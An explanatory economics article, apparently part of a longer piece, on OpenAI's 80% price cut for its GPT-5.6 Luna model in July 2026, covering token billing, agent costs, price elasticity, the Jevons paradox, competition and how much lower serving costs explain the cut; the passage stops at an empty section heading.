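# OpenAI's 80% price cut on its Luna model and the tenfold rise in usage

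## Luna, token prices and price sensitivity

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its newest family, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. In September its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the cut had helped increase usage roughly tenfold. To judge whether that is a large response to an 80% cut, readers need to know what OpenAI counts and bills, and how economists measure the response of sales to price.

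### Tokens and billing

Language models process and produce text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token, so a 750-word article comes to about 1,000 tokens. Companies that build software on a model use an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive answers over the internet. The bill depends on the number of tokens in each request and answer.

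Input tokens are the text the customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model writes. Output usually costs several times as much. According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of model prices and usage, this is because a model reads a prompt in a single pass but has to generate its answer step by step. The median ratio of output price to input price in the study's data was three, compared with six for Luna. Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer, which the customer never sees but OpenAI bills as output.

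When a request begins with text that the model has already processed for an earlier request, OpenAI can reuse the stored result instead of computing it again. These cached tokens cost 90% less than the normal input price. Tokens cost 1.25 times the normal input price when they are first stored.

*Context Has a Price* (2026), a study of coding agents, puts the bill into one line:

cost = U + cC + pO

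U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens. The prices of cached input and output relative to uncached input are c and p, which for Luna are 0.1 and 6. Neither ratio changed in July. The cached rate fell from $0.10 in the University of Florida's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, a launch-period price listing, to $0.02 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the same 80% cut as for input and output. Any given mix of tokens therefore cost a fifth as much afterwards.

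### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading what they return. Each step is a new request that normally includes the conversation so far, so the customer pays again for everything the agent has already read and written.

Suppose an agent running on Luna has 100,000 tokens of context, and its next step adds 1,000 tokens of search results and 500 tokens of output. At launch prices, rereading the existing context cost 1 cent, or about 70% of the step's total cost. Reading and storing the search results cost about an eighth of a cent, and generating the output cost 0.3 cents.

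Logs of real sessions show the same pattern. In the software-engineering sessions behind *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), cached tokens made up 94.75% of the total and output 0.36%, or about 260 tokens reread for every one written. Rereading also grew over a session, from 70,000 cached tokens per turn in the first tenth to 372,000 in the last. Its share of the cost is smaller because cached tokens are cheap. *TraceLab* (2026), which priced coding sessions at published API rates, put rereading at 59.5% of the cost, newly added text at 29.2% and output at 11.2%. The blogger Max Woolf gives a much higher figure for rereading, 96% to 99% of "token expenditure", in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), which is close to the measured share of tokens but far above the measured share of cost. As context grew, rereading's share of cost in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient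 Agent Harnesses* (2026) rose from 13% to 53% in one set of logs and from 30% to 73% in another.

Token counts are an awkward measure of how much people use a model. The count can rise steeply because sessions get longer, even if people don't start more of them. Revenue then rises more slowly than the count, since most of the additional tokens sell at a tenth of the input price. A few customers can also move the total. In *TraceLab*, the average session cost $9.70 and the median $0.61, while the top 1% of sessions cost $178 or more each.

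### The GPT-5.6 family

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It first limited access to a small group of partners, which it said the US government had requested, and then released the models generally on 9 July. The family has three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, named for levels of capability that OpenAI means to keep from one generation to the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the launch prices in dollars per million tokens; the cached rates are calculated from the 90% discount.

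| Model | Intended for | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sol | The hardest work | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Terra | Everyday work | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
| Luna | High-volume, cost-sensitive work | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |

Luna suits jobs that a business repeats thousands of times. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) recommends the smaller models for extracting information from documents, interactions that need fast responses and routine steps in longer agent tasks. A programming team might use Sol to plan a change and Luna to make it and run the tests. The gap in ability between the two models is smaller than the gap in price. Luna scored 51.2 at launch on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Sol scored 58.9 at five times Luna's price per token.

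A model with five times the price per token doesn't necessarily cost five times as much to use, though. In one launch comparison, OpenAI reported that Luna nearly matched the best score of GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, "at less than half the estimated cost". GPT-5.5 cost the same per token as Sol, or five times as much as Luna. Luna would therefore have cost a fifth as much if both models had used the same number of tokens, so it probably used more.

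Luna's starting price was high for its tier. OpenAI says the model roughly corresponds to the "nano" tier of its earlier GPT-5 families, and it lists GPT-5.4 nano at $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output. Luna launched at about five times those prices. It cost even more than GPT-5.4 mini, one tier up, as ndurner (2026) pointed out at the time in *GPT 5.6 release*. The July cut brought Luna almost exactly to the nano price, which makes the 80% reduction look a little less extraordinary, although customers were getting a newer model.

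Paying subscribers can also use Luna outside the API, in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where usage counts against an allowance and is not billed per token. On 22 September OpenAI released a second Luna model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The 80% cut applied only to the GPT-5.6 model.

### Open-weight models and OpenRouter

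OpenAI keeps Luna's weights private, so anyone who wants to sell access to the model needs a contract with OpenAI. Weights are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that make a model work. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, publish their models' weights under licences that let others use them. Any company with enough suitable chips can download one of these open-weight models, run it and charge for access without having paid to train it.

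Sellers of the same open-weight model offer nearly the same product, so they compete on price and speed. Demirer and colleagues, who call these models open-source, counted 14 that customers could buy from at least ten companies in late 2025. At equal benchmark scores, open models cost 87% less than closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026, cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output according to Woolf, so its output price was less than a twentieth of Luna's at launch. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) described this competition as a fight between US companies and cheaper Chinese rivals for cost-conscious customers.

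Developers of closed models had mostly avoided such price wars. In Demirer and colleagues' data, which run to December 2025, most closed models kept their launch price while on sale, and new versions tended to launch at the same price as the old ones. OpenAI, by contrast, cut Luna's price three weeks after its general release.

Much of the public evidence on how customers respond to prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers a single API for hundreds of models and sends each request to a company that hosts the chosen model. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, which OpenAI does not do for its own API.

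### Measuring price sensitivity

Economists call the strength of the response to price the price elasticity of demand. For a price cut of any size, one can calculate it as

elasticity = log(usage multiple) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price)

The usage multiple is usage after the cut divided by usage before it. The logarithms can have any base, as long as it is the same in the numerator and the denominator.

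Take an invented company that sells 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, for a revenue of $1,000. It halves the price to $5, so that the old price divided by the new is 2. What happens next depends on its customers:

| Tokens sold after the cut | Usage multiple | Elasticity | Revenue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 million | 1.5 | 0.58 | $750 |
| 200 million | 2 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 300 million | 3 | 1.58 | $1,500 |

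Usage rises in every row, but revenue rises only in the last. Revenue is price times quantity, so after a cut it is multiplied by the usage multiple divided by the price ratio. Revenue grows if the usage multiple is larger than the price ratio. The logarithm in the formula's numerator is then larger than the one in the denominator, so the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the additional sales make up for the lower price. Luna's price ratio is 5, so usage had to rise fivefold for OpenAI to take in as much as before.

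Textbooks often define elasticity as the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price, which works well enough only for small changes. If a price falls by 2% and usage rises by 3%, this method gives 1.5 and the formula with logarithms gives 1.46. For Luna, the two results are far apart. A tenfold rise in usage is an increase of 900%, and dividing 900 by 80 gives 11.25, which would mean that AI companies' customers are extremely sensitive to price. The formula with logarithms gives 1.43.

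A price can fall by at most 100%, while usage can rise by any percentage. Dividing the percentage change in usage by the percentage change in price therefore exaggerates the response to deep cuts. If Luna's usage had risen fivefold, revenue would have stayed the same, but this method would have given an elasticity of 5 (400 divided by 80). The result also depends on the direction of the price change. If OpenAI reversed the cut, raising the price by 400%, and usage fell by 90% to its old level, the elasticity would be 0.23 for the same customers at the same two prices. Using logarithms gives 1.43 in both directions. Demirer and colleagues also use logarithms when they estimate elasticities from market data, so their results are on the same scale.

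Any elasticity calculated with the formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the price cut caused the whole change in usage, which is doubtful because Luna had been on general sale for three weeks and was still gaining customers. The second is that the mix of tokens stayed the same. If the new usage consisted mainly of agents rereading their context, an elasticity based on token counts would imply more revenue than the new usage brought in.

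### The Jevons paradox

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. In the strict sense that Demirer and colleagues set out, the Jevons paradox occurs when a technical improvement makes a resource cheaper to use and demand grows so much that total consumption of the resource rises. In AI, the resource is computing power, or the electricity it uses. Tokens are the output, like the work factory owners got from coal.

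The Jevons paradox occurs when greater efficiency increases total use of a resource, not merely when people buy more because the price has fallen. Suppose engineers find a way to produce each token with a fifth of the computing, and the price falls by the same 80%. If usage triples, total computing falls to three-fifths of its previous level, so the efficiency gain has saved resources. If usage rises tenfold, total computing doubles, which is the Jevons paradox. The break-even point is a fivefold rise in usage, which again corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

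Writing about AI often blurs the distinction. OpenRouter's study of the summer discounts, *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, reports tokens and spending. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues describe the Jevons paradox as falling prices leading to a larger quantity demanded, which also describes an ordinary response to a price cut.

The elasticity test for the paradox also works only if the price fell because computing per token fell by about the same proportion. If OpenAI had instead cut Luna's price entirely out of its profit margin, each token would have taken as much computing as before. Tripling usage would then have tripled total computing, even with an elasticity well below 1 and no gain in efficiency.

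## The price cut of 30 July 2026

OpenAI announced the new prices in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) and applied them the same day. It cut the price of Luna by 80% and the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20%, but didn't change the price of Sol, the flagship. Cached input prices for Luna and Terra fell by the same percentages, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

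| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna | $1.00 → $0.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 | $6.00 → $1.20 |
| Terra | $2.50 → $2.00 | $0.25 → $0.20 | $15.00 → $12.00 |
| Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |

If a request to Luna has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the whole request, according to its page for the model.

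OpenAI gave Sol's API customers a faster option, called Fast mode, instead of a discount. Fast mode replaced Priority Processing and generates answers up to 2.5 times as fast as standard processing. It costs twice as much, at $10 for input and $60 for output. OpenAI says the answers are just as good.

Amazon, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Bedrock cloud service, made the same cuts on the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

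The price gaps between the three models widened. At launch, Terra cost 2.5 times as much per token as Luna, and Sol five times as much. After the cut, they cost 10 and 25 times as much. Terra had looked like poor value even before that. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026), published on 13 July, tested the models at different levels of reasoning effort. At every level of Terra, some setting of Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or scored equally well for less. Terra's customers therefore had good reason to try Luna after the cut, and any who switched raised Luna's usage and lowered Terra's.

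### What a fixed job cost

Suppose a company uses Luna to answer customer messages, each of which takes 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. A million messages use 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. At launch prices, the input cost $1,000 and the output $1,200, for a total of $2,200. After the cut, the input cost $200 and the output $240, for a total of $440.

If Luna also wrote 300 hidden reasoning tokens per message, the job would have cost $4,000 before the cut and $800 after it.

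The company could now process five million messages for the original $2,200. But a cheaper model doesn't make customers write in more often, so to use the other four million, the company would have to find new work for Luna or move work to it from another model.

Rival models were an obvious source of such work. The developer Simon Willison (2026) compared Luna's new price with those of the cheapest models from Google and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The next table applies his prices, and the DeepSeek price given earlier, to the same million messages. The costs are calculated as if every model used the same number of tokens, which is unlikely to be quite true.

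| Model | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $5,500 | $4,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2,200 | $440 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $550 | $550 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $196 | $196 |

Luna went from slightly more expensive than Haiku to less than a quarter of Haiku's price, and it became cheaper than Google's model. DeepSeek's model still cost less than half as much as Luna. Willison moved a demonstration website from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna. A switch like that increases Luna's usage without increasing total AI use.

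### Credits in Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI left subscription prices and quotas unchanged but made Luna and Terra use up those quotas more slowly in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Subscribers could therefore do more with either model before reaching their limits, as Hall noted in *OpenAI makes two GPT-5.6 models cheaper, expanding usage in ChatGPT*. Luna was available in those products to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, while Free and Go users had access only to Terra.

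OpenAI measures this usage in credits on many business plans. Its rate card for those plans lists Luna at 5 credits per million input tokens, 0.5 for cached input and 30 for output. Terra's rates are ten times as high. For both models, the credit rate is 25 times the API price in dollars.

A coding task in which Luna reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million cached ones and writes 20,000 uses 2.6 credits, of which 1 is for the new input, 1 for the cached input and 0.6 for the output. If OpenAI converted dollars to credits at the same rate in early July, the same task used 13 credits then.

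More usage through subscriptions doesn't necessarily bring in more money. If an API customer uses ten times as many Luna tokens after the cut, OpenAI's revenue from that customer doubles. If a subscriber does the same within the monthly quota, OpenAI receives only the monthly fee. Revenue from subscribers may even fall, because some who used to buy extra credits no longer need them.

According to the forum post, OpenAI also moved Auto-review from GPT-5.4 to Luna on 30 July and expected the feature to cost about a tenth as much. Auto-review is a feature of the ChatGPT app and Codex in which a second model checks an agent's actions, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. These checks are free for people signed in with a ChatGPT account and don't count towards their limits. The move added traffic to Luna whether or not customers responded to the lower price. If OpenAI includes that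 traffic in Luna's usage, customers' response to the price cut looks stronger than it was.

### The weeks before the cut

OpenAI cut Luna's price 21 days after launch, with no newer version to replace it. Price cuts often come months after a model's launch, as Axios noted in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*. But OpenAI was already considering lower prices before it announced Luna.

On 10 June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI might cut its prices drastically to win customers from Anthropic (Christy, 2026, *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic*). The next day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) described a more defensive-sounding plan, in which OpenAI was considering reducing token prices if Anthropic did so. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and said the discussions were unsettled. OpenAI's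 chief executive, Sam Altman, had meanwhile called AI costs "a huge issue" for businesses and said the company would help them get "more value for less spend", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Price Cuts as Competition With Anthropic Takes Shape*. Despite this talk of cuts, OpenAI announced Luna two weeks later at $1 and $6.

Some large customers had begun to limit their spending. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in about four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month per coding tool, SmarterX reported. Microsoft and Meta also moved to cap, redirect or scrutinise their AI spending, according to Quartz (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 companies and found that most had a hard cap. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 per employee per month, while Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. SemiAnalysis nevertheless thought the headlines were overblown,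 because businesses were still spending on AI and finding new uses for it.

Bills had grown even though tokens were getting cheaper. Reuters attributed this to AI companies switching from flat subscriptions to charging for usage, which had made the cost of a task higher and harder to predict.

Spending caps limit how much a price cut can raise revenue. Suppose a company has budgeted $10,000 a month for Luna and already spends all of it. After an 80% cut, the same money buys five times as many tokens, but OpenAI earns no more than before unless the company raises its total budget or moves money from another model's budget. If the Luna budget stays fixed, the elasticity cannot exceed 1.

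Customers who wanted to save money could also turn to Chinese open-weight models. Semafor reported that in June Anthropic's new Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some companies were saving up to 95% by using the most capable models only for complex tasks. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, head of the software company Kong, said that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compared using a leading model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". These are two executives' impressions, and they concern flagships, not small models like Luna. But the work customers were moving to cheaper models was often the routine kind that OpenAI had designed Luna to do.

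### Why OpenAI cut the price

OpenAI said it cut the price because GPT-5.6 had become cheaper to run, and that it was "passing those gains on to customers". It said the gains included a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model and an improvement of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. It also presented the price cut as part of its mission to make advanced AI widely available. Friar, the finance chief, described a commercial benefit in a passage quoted by TechSpot. She argued that better models bring wider adoption, which supports more investment, which makes the models better and more efficient.

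Reporters put more weight on competition and customers' worries about cost. Reuters wrote that scrutiny from businesses with large AI bills was forcing American labs to rethink their prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* gave OpenAI's explanation, then added that price pressure from Chinese companies and Microsoft had "likely played a role too". Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) treated the Luna cut as one move in a price war.

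Much of this was inference from the state of the market. The June reports are better evidence of a competitive motive because their sources knew about OpenAI's discussions, which began well before OpenAI announced any efficiency gains.

The pattern of the cuts also suggests that competition mattered. OpenAI said it had improved the models, the systems that run them and the software that connects them to tools. Improvements that broad should have made all three models cheaper to run, yet OpenAI took 80% off the price of Luna, 20% off Terra and nothing off Sol. The largest cut went to the model that competes most directly with cheap open-weight models. This is weak evidence at best, because the savings may have differed between models and Luna's high launch price left more room for a cut.

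Lower running costs and competition could both have led OpenAI to cut the price. Lower costs would have made the cut easier to afford, while competition would have discouraged the company from keeping the savings as profit. According to Reuters, OpenAI said that efficiency gains had "partly" enabled the lower prices.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, which Quartz noted put them under pressure to show that their businesses could last. Analysts told Reuters that lower prices might increase usage but strain both companies' finances before the share sales.

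### OpenAI's claims about value for money

OpenAI said that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier. It estimated that work costing $1 with those models costs about 6 cents with Luna, which is also almost nine times as fast. At Luna's launch price, before the 80% cut, the same work would have cost about 30 cents.

OpenAI compared Luna with Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model. It said that Luna did better on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. On those figures, Luna would already have been around 95% cheaper than Fable for this work in early July, when its price was five times as high. However, a better score on one benchmark doesn't mean that Luna is the better model in general.

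Some outside evidence supports the broader claim that Luna is good value. Artificial Analysis called it "particularly cost efficient" at its launch price. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI just made its cheapest AI model dramatically cheaper* (2026), Luna cost about 5 cents per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index after the cut and matched or beat some models that cost five to ten times as much.

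A customer's savings also depend on how many tokens Luna needs for the job. OpenAI's builder's guide gives an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% at a total cost of $33.27, and Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33 at its launch price. Luna's run was 25 times cheaper, but its price per token was only five times lower, so it must have used far fewer tokens, about a fifth as many if the mix of input and output was similar. Luna probably used more tokens than GPT-5.5 in the launch comparison where it cost a little less than half as much. At the July prices, Luna's BrowseComp run would cost about 27 cents.

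OpenAI's announcement also quoted Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which makes tools for building software with AI. Catasta said that Luna was "unlocking use cases" that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. OpenAI chose the quotation, and it includes no figures, but it describes new work for AI, whereas Willison had moved existing work from a competitor.

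## How much of the cut lower running costs explain

The two efficiency gains that OpenAI quantified, 20% in serving costs and more than 15% in generating tokens, would together cut costs by about 30%. That leaves most of Luna's 80% price cut unexplained. The rest must have come from savings OpenAI didn't quantify or from its profit margin on Luna.

### What determines the cost of a token

A company that runs a language model pays mainly for GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. It pays for them whether they are busy or idle, so a token's cost depends on how much chip time it uses.

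To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that runs on one chip and answers short prompts:

chip time per token = the larger of pN ÷ (bB) and 2N ÷ C

N is the number of weights, and p is the number of bytes per weight. The chip reads B bytes and performs C operations per second, and processes requests in batches of b. Reading the weights takes pN ÷ (bB) seconds per token, because the requests in a batch share the reading time. The arithmetic takes 2N ÷ C seconds per token, because each token needs about two operations per weight. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the cost.

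In both cases, a model with half as many weights takes half as much chip time per token at the same batch size. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so its chip time per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use.

Batch size can matter even more. Suppose a hypothetical model with 10 billion weights of two bytes each runs on Nvidia's H100 chip, which Erdil assumes rents for $2 an hour. The H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 6 milliseconds.

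| Requests processed together | Chip cost per million output tokens |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | $3.33 |
| 10 | $0.33 |
| 100 | $0.033 |
| 300 | $0.011 |
| 600 | $0.011 |

Once a batch reaches about 300 requests, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory, and larger batches save nothing more. A model with few users gets too few requests to fill its batches, so new customers make each token cheaper to produce. OpenAI probably had enough traffic to fill Luna's batches before the price cut, in which case the additional usage would have saved little.

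The costs in the table are for a chip that is never idle and always works at full speed. If it ran at only 15% of its maximum arithmetic rate, the lowest cost would be about 7.5 cents instead of 1.1. Faster replies also cost more. Spreading a model over many chips speeds up each reply, but the chips spend more time exchanging results. In Erdil's analysis of large multi-chip systems, the fastest possible set-up costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

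Long contexts add to the cost. For each new token, the chip must also read the key-value cache, which holds stored results for everything earlier in that request, as *SnowballCost* (2026) describes in its cost model. Requests share the weights but usually not this cache. If the invented model stores 50,000 bytes per token of context, an agent with 100,000 tokens takes up 5 gigabytes, and an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for the weights and only 12 such agents. A million output tokens would then cost about $1.10, a hundred times as much as with 300 short requests. Some newer designs need much less storage because only some of their layers keep a cache that grows with the context.

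Caching input between requests also lowers costs, but customers already get a discount on cached input, so their bills fall as more of their input comes from the cache, without any change in list prices.

Outsiders can't calculate Luna's cost from the formula because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.6's parameter count or architecture, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted at the preview.

### What OpenAI changed

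On 29 July, the day before the price cut, OpenAI published an engineering account, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Most of the improvements it covers keep chips from sitting idle or repeating work.

Load balancing determines which chips handle which requests. OpenAI first routes a request by location, available capacity and chip type. Within a cluster, it considers how busy each copy of the model is, the length of the request's context and where a useful cache exists. It then divides the work among the chips running that copy. Without good routing, a few long agent sessions might fill one server's memory while another server runs half-empty batches. Sol analysed real traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked and tested new routing strategies. OpenAI said these changes alone "dramatically reduced" serving costs, but it gave no figure.

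Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. A chip can sit idle while it waits for data to move through memory or for another operation to finish. Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and it rewrote OpenAI's production kernels. OpenAI said the kernel work cut total serving costs by 20%.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts the first three. The large model replaces the fourth with its own token, so one pass through its weights produces four tokens instead of one. A better draft model gets more guesses accepted. The method helps most when the bottleneck is reading the weights rather than arithmetic, because checking wrong guesses wastes arithmetic.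 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its own draft model, and OpenAI said these experiments increased token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

OpenAI also used Sol to choose batch sizes, ways of dividing the model among chips and cache settings for different kinds of work. Engineers had previously relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. OpenAI gave no figure for these savings either.

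Other improvements reduced the number of tokens a task needs. Codex and ChatGPT Work now load tool descriptions only when an agent needs them and normally limit each tool's output to 10,000 tokens. They also add new material at the end of the context, so the earlier part still matches the cache. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar gave a similar example from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. Better handling of context and of earlier reasoning raised Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. Changes like these lower a customer's bill at any list price, but they don't make an individual token cheaper to produce, so they can't explain a lower price per token.

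OpenAI said Sol rewrote kernels "autonomously" and launched and monitored the draft model's training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. For load balancing and configuration, OpenAI described Sol more as a tool that its engineers used. It also invested in software to check that Sol's kernels calculate correctly. In the price announcement a day later, OpenAI called the whole effort a "human-led process" and said the kernel work had "helped" to achieve the 20% reduction. It hasn't said how much its engineers would have saved without Sol.

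### Why the published savings come to about 30%

Suppose serving a certain number of tokens used to cost $1.00. A 20% saving lowers that to $0.80. If the same chips then generate 15% more tokens, the cost falls to $0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about $0.70. Together, the two gains save about 30% if they are independent and both apply in full.

A 30% price cut would have left Luna at $0.70 for input and about $4.20 for output. OpenAI charged $0.20 and $1.20, a further reduction of 71%.

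Even 30% is probably too high for Luna. Speculative decoding speeds up only the writing of output, not the processing of input. Sol improved its own draft model, not Luna's, and a small model like Luna has less to gain from the technique because its draft model must be even smaller to save much work. In its price announcement, OpenAI tied the 20% to "the model" in a passage about Sol. Friar applied it to "our models", but OpenAI has not published a figure for Luna.

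Luna's launch price may also have reflected some of the savings already. The engineering account of 29 July still used that price, describing Luna as 80% cheaper than Sol, and attributed GPT-5.6's value for money to the optimisations. Any saving that OpenAI had counted on when it set the $1 price can't also explain the cut to $0.20.

Load balancing and better configuration seem unlikely to have supplied the missing 71%, which would have required producing about 3.5 times as many tokens from the same chips. "Dramatically" could describe a large gain, but it would be odd for OpenAI to publish a 20% saving and leave out one of 71%. Savings on that scale should also have lowered the price of Sol, for which OpenAI reported the gains, but Sol got no discount in July. Woolf dates Sol's first price cut to 21 August, when OpenAI took about 20% off for three months.

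Cheaper hardware doesn't explain the rest of the cut. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, the investor Tunguz (2026) found in early August that rents for Nvidia's newer B200 chips had held flat, while contract prices for the memory used in AI chips had risen by 20%. Tunguz thought the Luna cut was "either a market-capture push or a fundamental cost breakthrough". If Luna had launched with a high enough margin, OpenAI could have made the cut without a breakthrough.

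### How much margin Luna had to lose

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service. If the 30% saving applied to Luna in full, the model would have needed a gross margin of at least 71% at launch to cover its serving costs after the price cut. OpenAI hasn't published Luna's margin, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The price of GPT-5.4 nano, about a fifth of Luna's launch price, suggests that OpenAI's margin on Luna was high at launch. If the two models cost about the same to run, OpenAI could have sold Luna at the nano price from the start. But Luna is newer and more capable, so it may well be larger and so cost more to run.

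Prices for open-weight models give a rough idea of serving costs, because the companies that host them compete closely. Erdil cites prices of 20 cents per million tokens for the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 90 cents for the one with 70 billion, and estimates that hosts charged less than twice what they paid to rent the chips. That estimate implies a chip cost of roughly 10 to 20 cents per million tokens for the smaller model and 45 to 90 cents for the larger.

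For the customer-service job described earlier, with five input tokens for every output token, OpenAI charged an average of $1.83 per million tokens for Luna at launch and 37 cents after the cut. If Luna costs as much to run as the small Llama model, it was very profitable at launch and still makes money. If it costs as much to run as the large one, it was profitable at launch but now loses money. Newer chips and software should have lowered running costs since Erdil's estimates, while long agent sessions would raise them.

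Codesota (2026) put margins much higher in an analysis published in June, before Luna's release. It calculated that a $200 OpenAI subscription could buy tokens worth $14,000 at list prices. If the fee covers the cost of serving those tokens, that cost is at most 1.4% of the list price, which means a gross margin of at least 98.6%. At that margin, OpenAI could easily have afforded to cut Luna's price by 80%. But the calculation assumes OpenAI doesn't lose money on its heaviest subscribers, and Codesota warned that it may. Companies that sell flat monthly plans often lose money on their heaviest users and make it back on everyone else.

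Broader accounts suggest lower margins. According to Particle News, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of about $7.5 billion, a gross margin of 43%. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated about 30% for GPT-5. If Luna had launched with a margin of 43%, serving it would have cost 57 cents for every dollar of revenue. A 30% saving would have reduced that to 40 cents, but after the price cut the same tokens brought in only 20 cents. But these figures cover much more than one small API model, and Luna's margin could have been far from the average.

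### Savings from before July

OpenAI may also have had savings that it hadn't yet passed on. The Information reported in June that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues they could more than halve the cost of running existing models. OpenAI tried the techniques on ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred Nvidia GPUs to serve them. The report relied on one unnamed source, who didn't say what the techniques were. One possibility is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bytes and so reduces p in Erdil's formula. Quantisation can make a model's answers worse, but Woolf saw no sign that OpenAI had sacrificed quality to lower its prices.

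龙's *OpenAI压缩推理成本50%，对外发动价格战、对内严守机密*, a commentary on a Chinese financial news site, argued that the savings would let OpenAI fight a price war and keep a healthy margin. That assumes the techniques work beyond the small service for ChatGPT guests where OpenAI tried them. Guests can use only a few of ChatGPT's features, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* called it an open question whether the gains would carry over to the full product.

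If the June techniques had also halved Luna's costs, and OpenAI had not included that saving in the launch price, the total saving by the end of July would have been about 65%. That is still less than the 80% price cut, and it may count some savings twice, because the June techniques could be among those OpenAI described in July. The next table shows Luna's gross margin under different assumptions about its launch cost.

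| Serving cost as a share of launch price | Margin at launch | After the cut, with costs 30% lower | After the cut, with costs 65% lower |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90% | 65% | 83% |
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| 40% | 60% | −40% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | −110% | −5% |

With the larger saving, Luna would break even after the cut if its launch margin had been about 43%, the same as OpenAI's average for 2025. OpenAI could therefore have afforded the price cut without an unusually high launch margin, but only if the June savings applied to Luna in full.

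### A thinner margin or a loss

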